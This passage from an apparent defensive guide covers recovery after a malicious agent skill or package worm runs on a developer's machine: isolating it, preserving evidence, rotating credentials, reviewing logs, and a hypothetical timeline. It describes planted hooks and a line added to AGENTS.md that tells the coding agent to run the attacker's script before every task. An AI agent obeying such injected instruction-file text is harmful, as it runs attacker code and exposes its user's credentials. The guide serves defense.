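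Disconnecting the computer from the network blocks this trap, which the newer versions use, because GitHub's rejection can't reach the monitor. It also stops the malware from sending out more data. But the worm's November 2025 version wiped the machine if it found no way to send data out, according to Assured (2025). Disconnecting is still the better choice, but no first step is safe against every version, so the best protection is a backup stored away from the computer.

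### The order of response

Marinho's procedure for the August attack also suits a malicious skill that has run code:

1. **Isolate the machine.** Turn off Wi-Fi and unplug any network cable, but leave the computer on, because shutting it down erases evidence in its memory. Don't open the agent or the affected project, since either could start a hook.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the package, the agent's transcripts, its memory and settings files, and any monitor files to an empty external drive. Cleaning up first would destroy the record of what happened. A company should have a specialist copy the whole disk.
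3. **Stop the persistent parts.** End the monitor and remove its start-up entry. Then remove the hooks, editor tasks, scheduled jobs and unfamiliar login keys, along with any added lines in the agent's memory and instruction files.
4. **Replace credentials from a clean device.** Malware on the infected computer could steal the new ones. Start with any token that can publish packages, because the worm uses those to spread, and then replace code-hosting tokens, cloud keys and everything else the agent could read.
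5. **Check what the attacker did.** Look for new repositories, published packages, logins and cloud activity since the infection began.
6. **Rebuild the machine.** Erase it and reinstall the operating system. The attacker could have run any code, so removing the files that researchers have listed may not remove everything.

The third step makes it safer to revoke the tokens, but it doesn't make the computer trustworthy again.

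Attackers can use stolen credentials until the user revokes them. *wfx-loot* (Bailey, 2026) describes attackers who used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts in November to run a secret-stealing script in at least 1,835 repositories. The first three steps should therefore take about an hour, not days. If the user sees that someone is already misusing a credential, she can revoke it from another device as soon as the infected computer is offline. She must then keep that computer offline until she has removed the monitor or erased the disk.

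Deleting a malicious skill and checking the agent's memory and instruction files may be enough if the skill contained only text and the transcripts show that the agent ran no commands for it. If the records are incomplete, it is safer to assume that code ran.

### Reinfection and missed credentials

A company can undo its own cleanup by restoring infected software. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases handled by the incident response company Sygnia. Some victims had published poisoned packages to their customers and also used those packages internally, as did the company in Mandiant's report. A rebuilt system could install the package when it came back online and start the infection again.

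Sygnia advises companies to freeze the affected build systems and rebuild them from sources known to be clean. They should also look for extra build machines, because some variants registered their own. A home user faces the same problem if she restores a backup that includes the agent's settings. She should restore her documents but reinstall programs from their makers, and read any instruction file before putting it back.

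Credentials are easy to miss too. With some services, creating a new key doesn't cancel the old one, so the user has to revoke the old key separately. Sygnia found that companies can have thousands of secrets to check, and that without a shared list, two teams may replace the same key and both miss another.

Missing a single token can be enough to let attackers in. The software company Grafana Labs detected the May attack on the day it happened and quickly replaced many GitHub tokens, but the attackers got in with one it had missed. The company's *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* says the data it had at the time suggested that it had replaced them all.

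### What the agent read and sent

To find out what an attacker may have taken, the user first needs to know when the malicious code started running. In the August attack, the monitor saved its start time in a file. Without such a file, the agent's transcripts may show when the agent first opened the skill or ran its script. She can then compare several records from that time onward.

| Record | What it can show | What is often missing |
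|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | Files the agent opened and commands it ran | What a script did once it was running |
| Code host's audit log | Repository downloads and newly authorised apps, with times and network addresses | Build records that the attacker deleted |
| Cloud provider's log | Actions taken with the key | Downloads of individual files, unless the owner had turned on that logging |
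| Email account's records | Logins, connected apps, forwarding rules and sent mail | Which messages a connected program read |
| Proxy or firewall log | Addresses contacted and the amount of data sent | The contents of encrypted traffic |

Most home users have no proxy log, and personal computers don't normally record every file a program opens. Even a company with good network records might have missed the May worm's traffic. The worm encrypted the stolen data and sent it partly through a private messaging network and partly through GitHub, which developers' computers contact all the time.

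Attackers may also remove their traces. In the November campaign, they reversed their changes and deleted the build record within about a minute, so a compromised repository could look clean. Bailey advises searching for a pull request titled "docs: dependency audit notes", which the attackers opened first. Records held by an outside service are generally more reliable than files on the infected computer, which malware can edit.

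The malicious package may also have stolen the transcripts. Snyk found that the May worm collected Claude Code's session histories, which can include passwords from earlier conversations. The user should search her saved transcripts for such secrets and replace those too.

The records will usually be too incomplete to prove that a particular secret is safe, so the user should replace every credential that the malicious code could have reached, even if no log shows anyone using it. This also applies if the user stopped the installation partway through. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) notes that malicious packages have stolen credentials even when the user cancelled the installation after the malicious code had started.

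### One laptop, hour by hour

In this hypothetical case, a developer at a small company installs a skill for formatting reports. Her agent has a code-hosting token, a cloud key and access to her email. The skill's script runs at 9:12, and at 14:00 she reads a warning that the skill is malicious.

- **14:00.** She turns off the laptop's Wi-Fi, leaves the laptop on and closes the lid of nothing else she might be tempted to use: no agent, no editor.
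- **14:05.** On her phone, she lists the three credentials and looks at the company's cloud account. Nobody has started any new machines, so she doesn't need to revoke the key early.
- **14:15.** She copies the skill, the transcripts, and the agent's settings and memory files to an empty drive. She also finds and copies the files of a token monitor, which give its start time as 9:12.
- **14:50.** She stops the monitor and removes its start-up entry. She then deletes a hook from the agent's settings and a line in AGENTS.md that tells the agent to run the skill's script before every task.
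- **15:05.** She moves to a colleague's computer that has never opened her projects. She starts with her email, because an attacker could use it to reset other passwords. She changes the password, signs out all devices, disconnects the agent and checks for forwarding rules.
- **15:10.** She revokes the code-hosting token and then the cloud key. The token was exposed for almost six hours, of which her preparations account for 70 minutes.
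- **15:30.** The code host's log shows that someone at an unfamiliar address downloaded two private repositories at 9:20 and added a settings file to a third. The cloud log shows one failed attempt to list stored files. Nothing shows which emails the script read, so she assumes it could have copied all of them.
- **16:15.** She deletes the added settings file through the code host's website, without downloading the repository. She replaces the passwords stored in the two copied repositories and warns everyone who has opened the third since 9:20.
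- **17:00.** She erases the laptop and reinstalls its operating system. She restores her documents from the previous night's backup, but not the agent's settings or skills.
- **The next morning.** She gives the agent a new token that can change only one repository. It gets no cloud key or email access until a task requires them.
- **A week later.** She checks the cloud bill, the code host's log and her email logins again, in case the attacker kept a credential she had missed.
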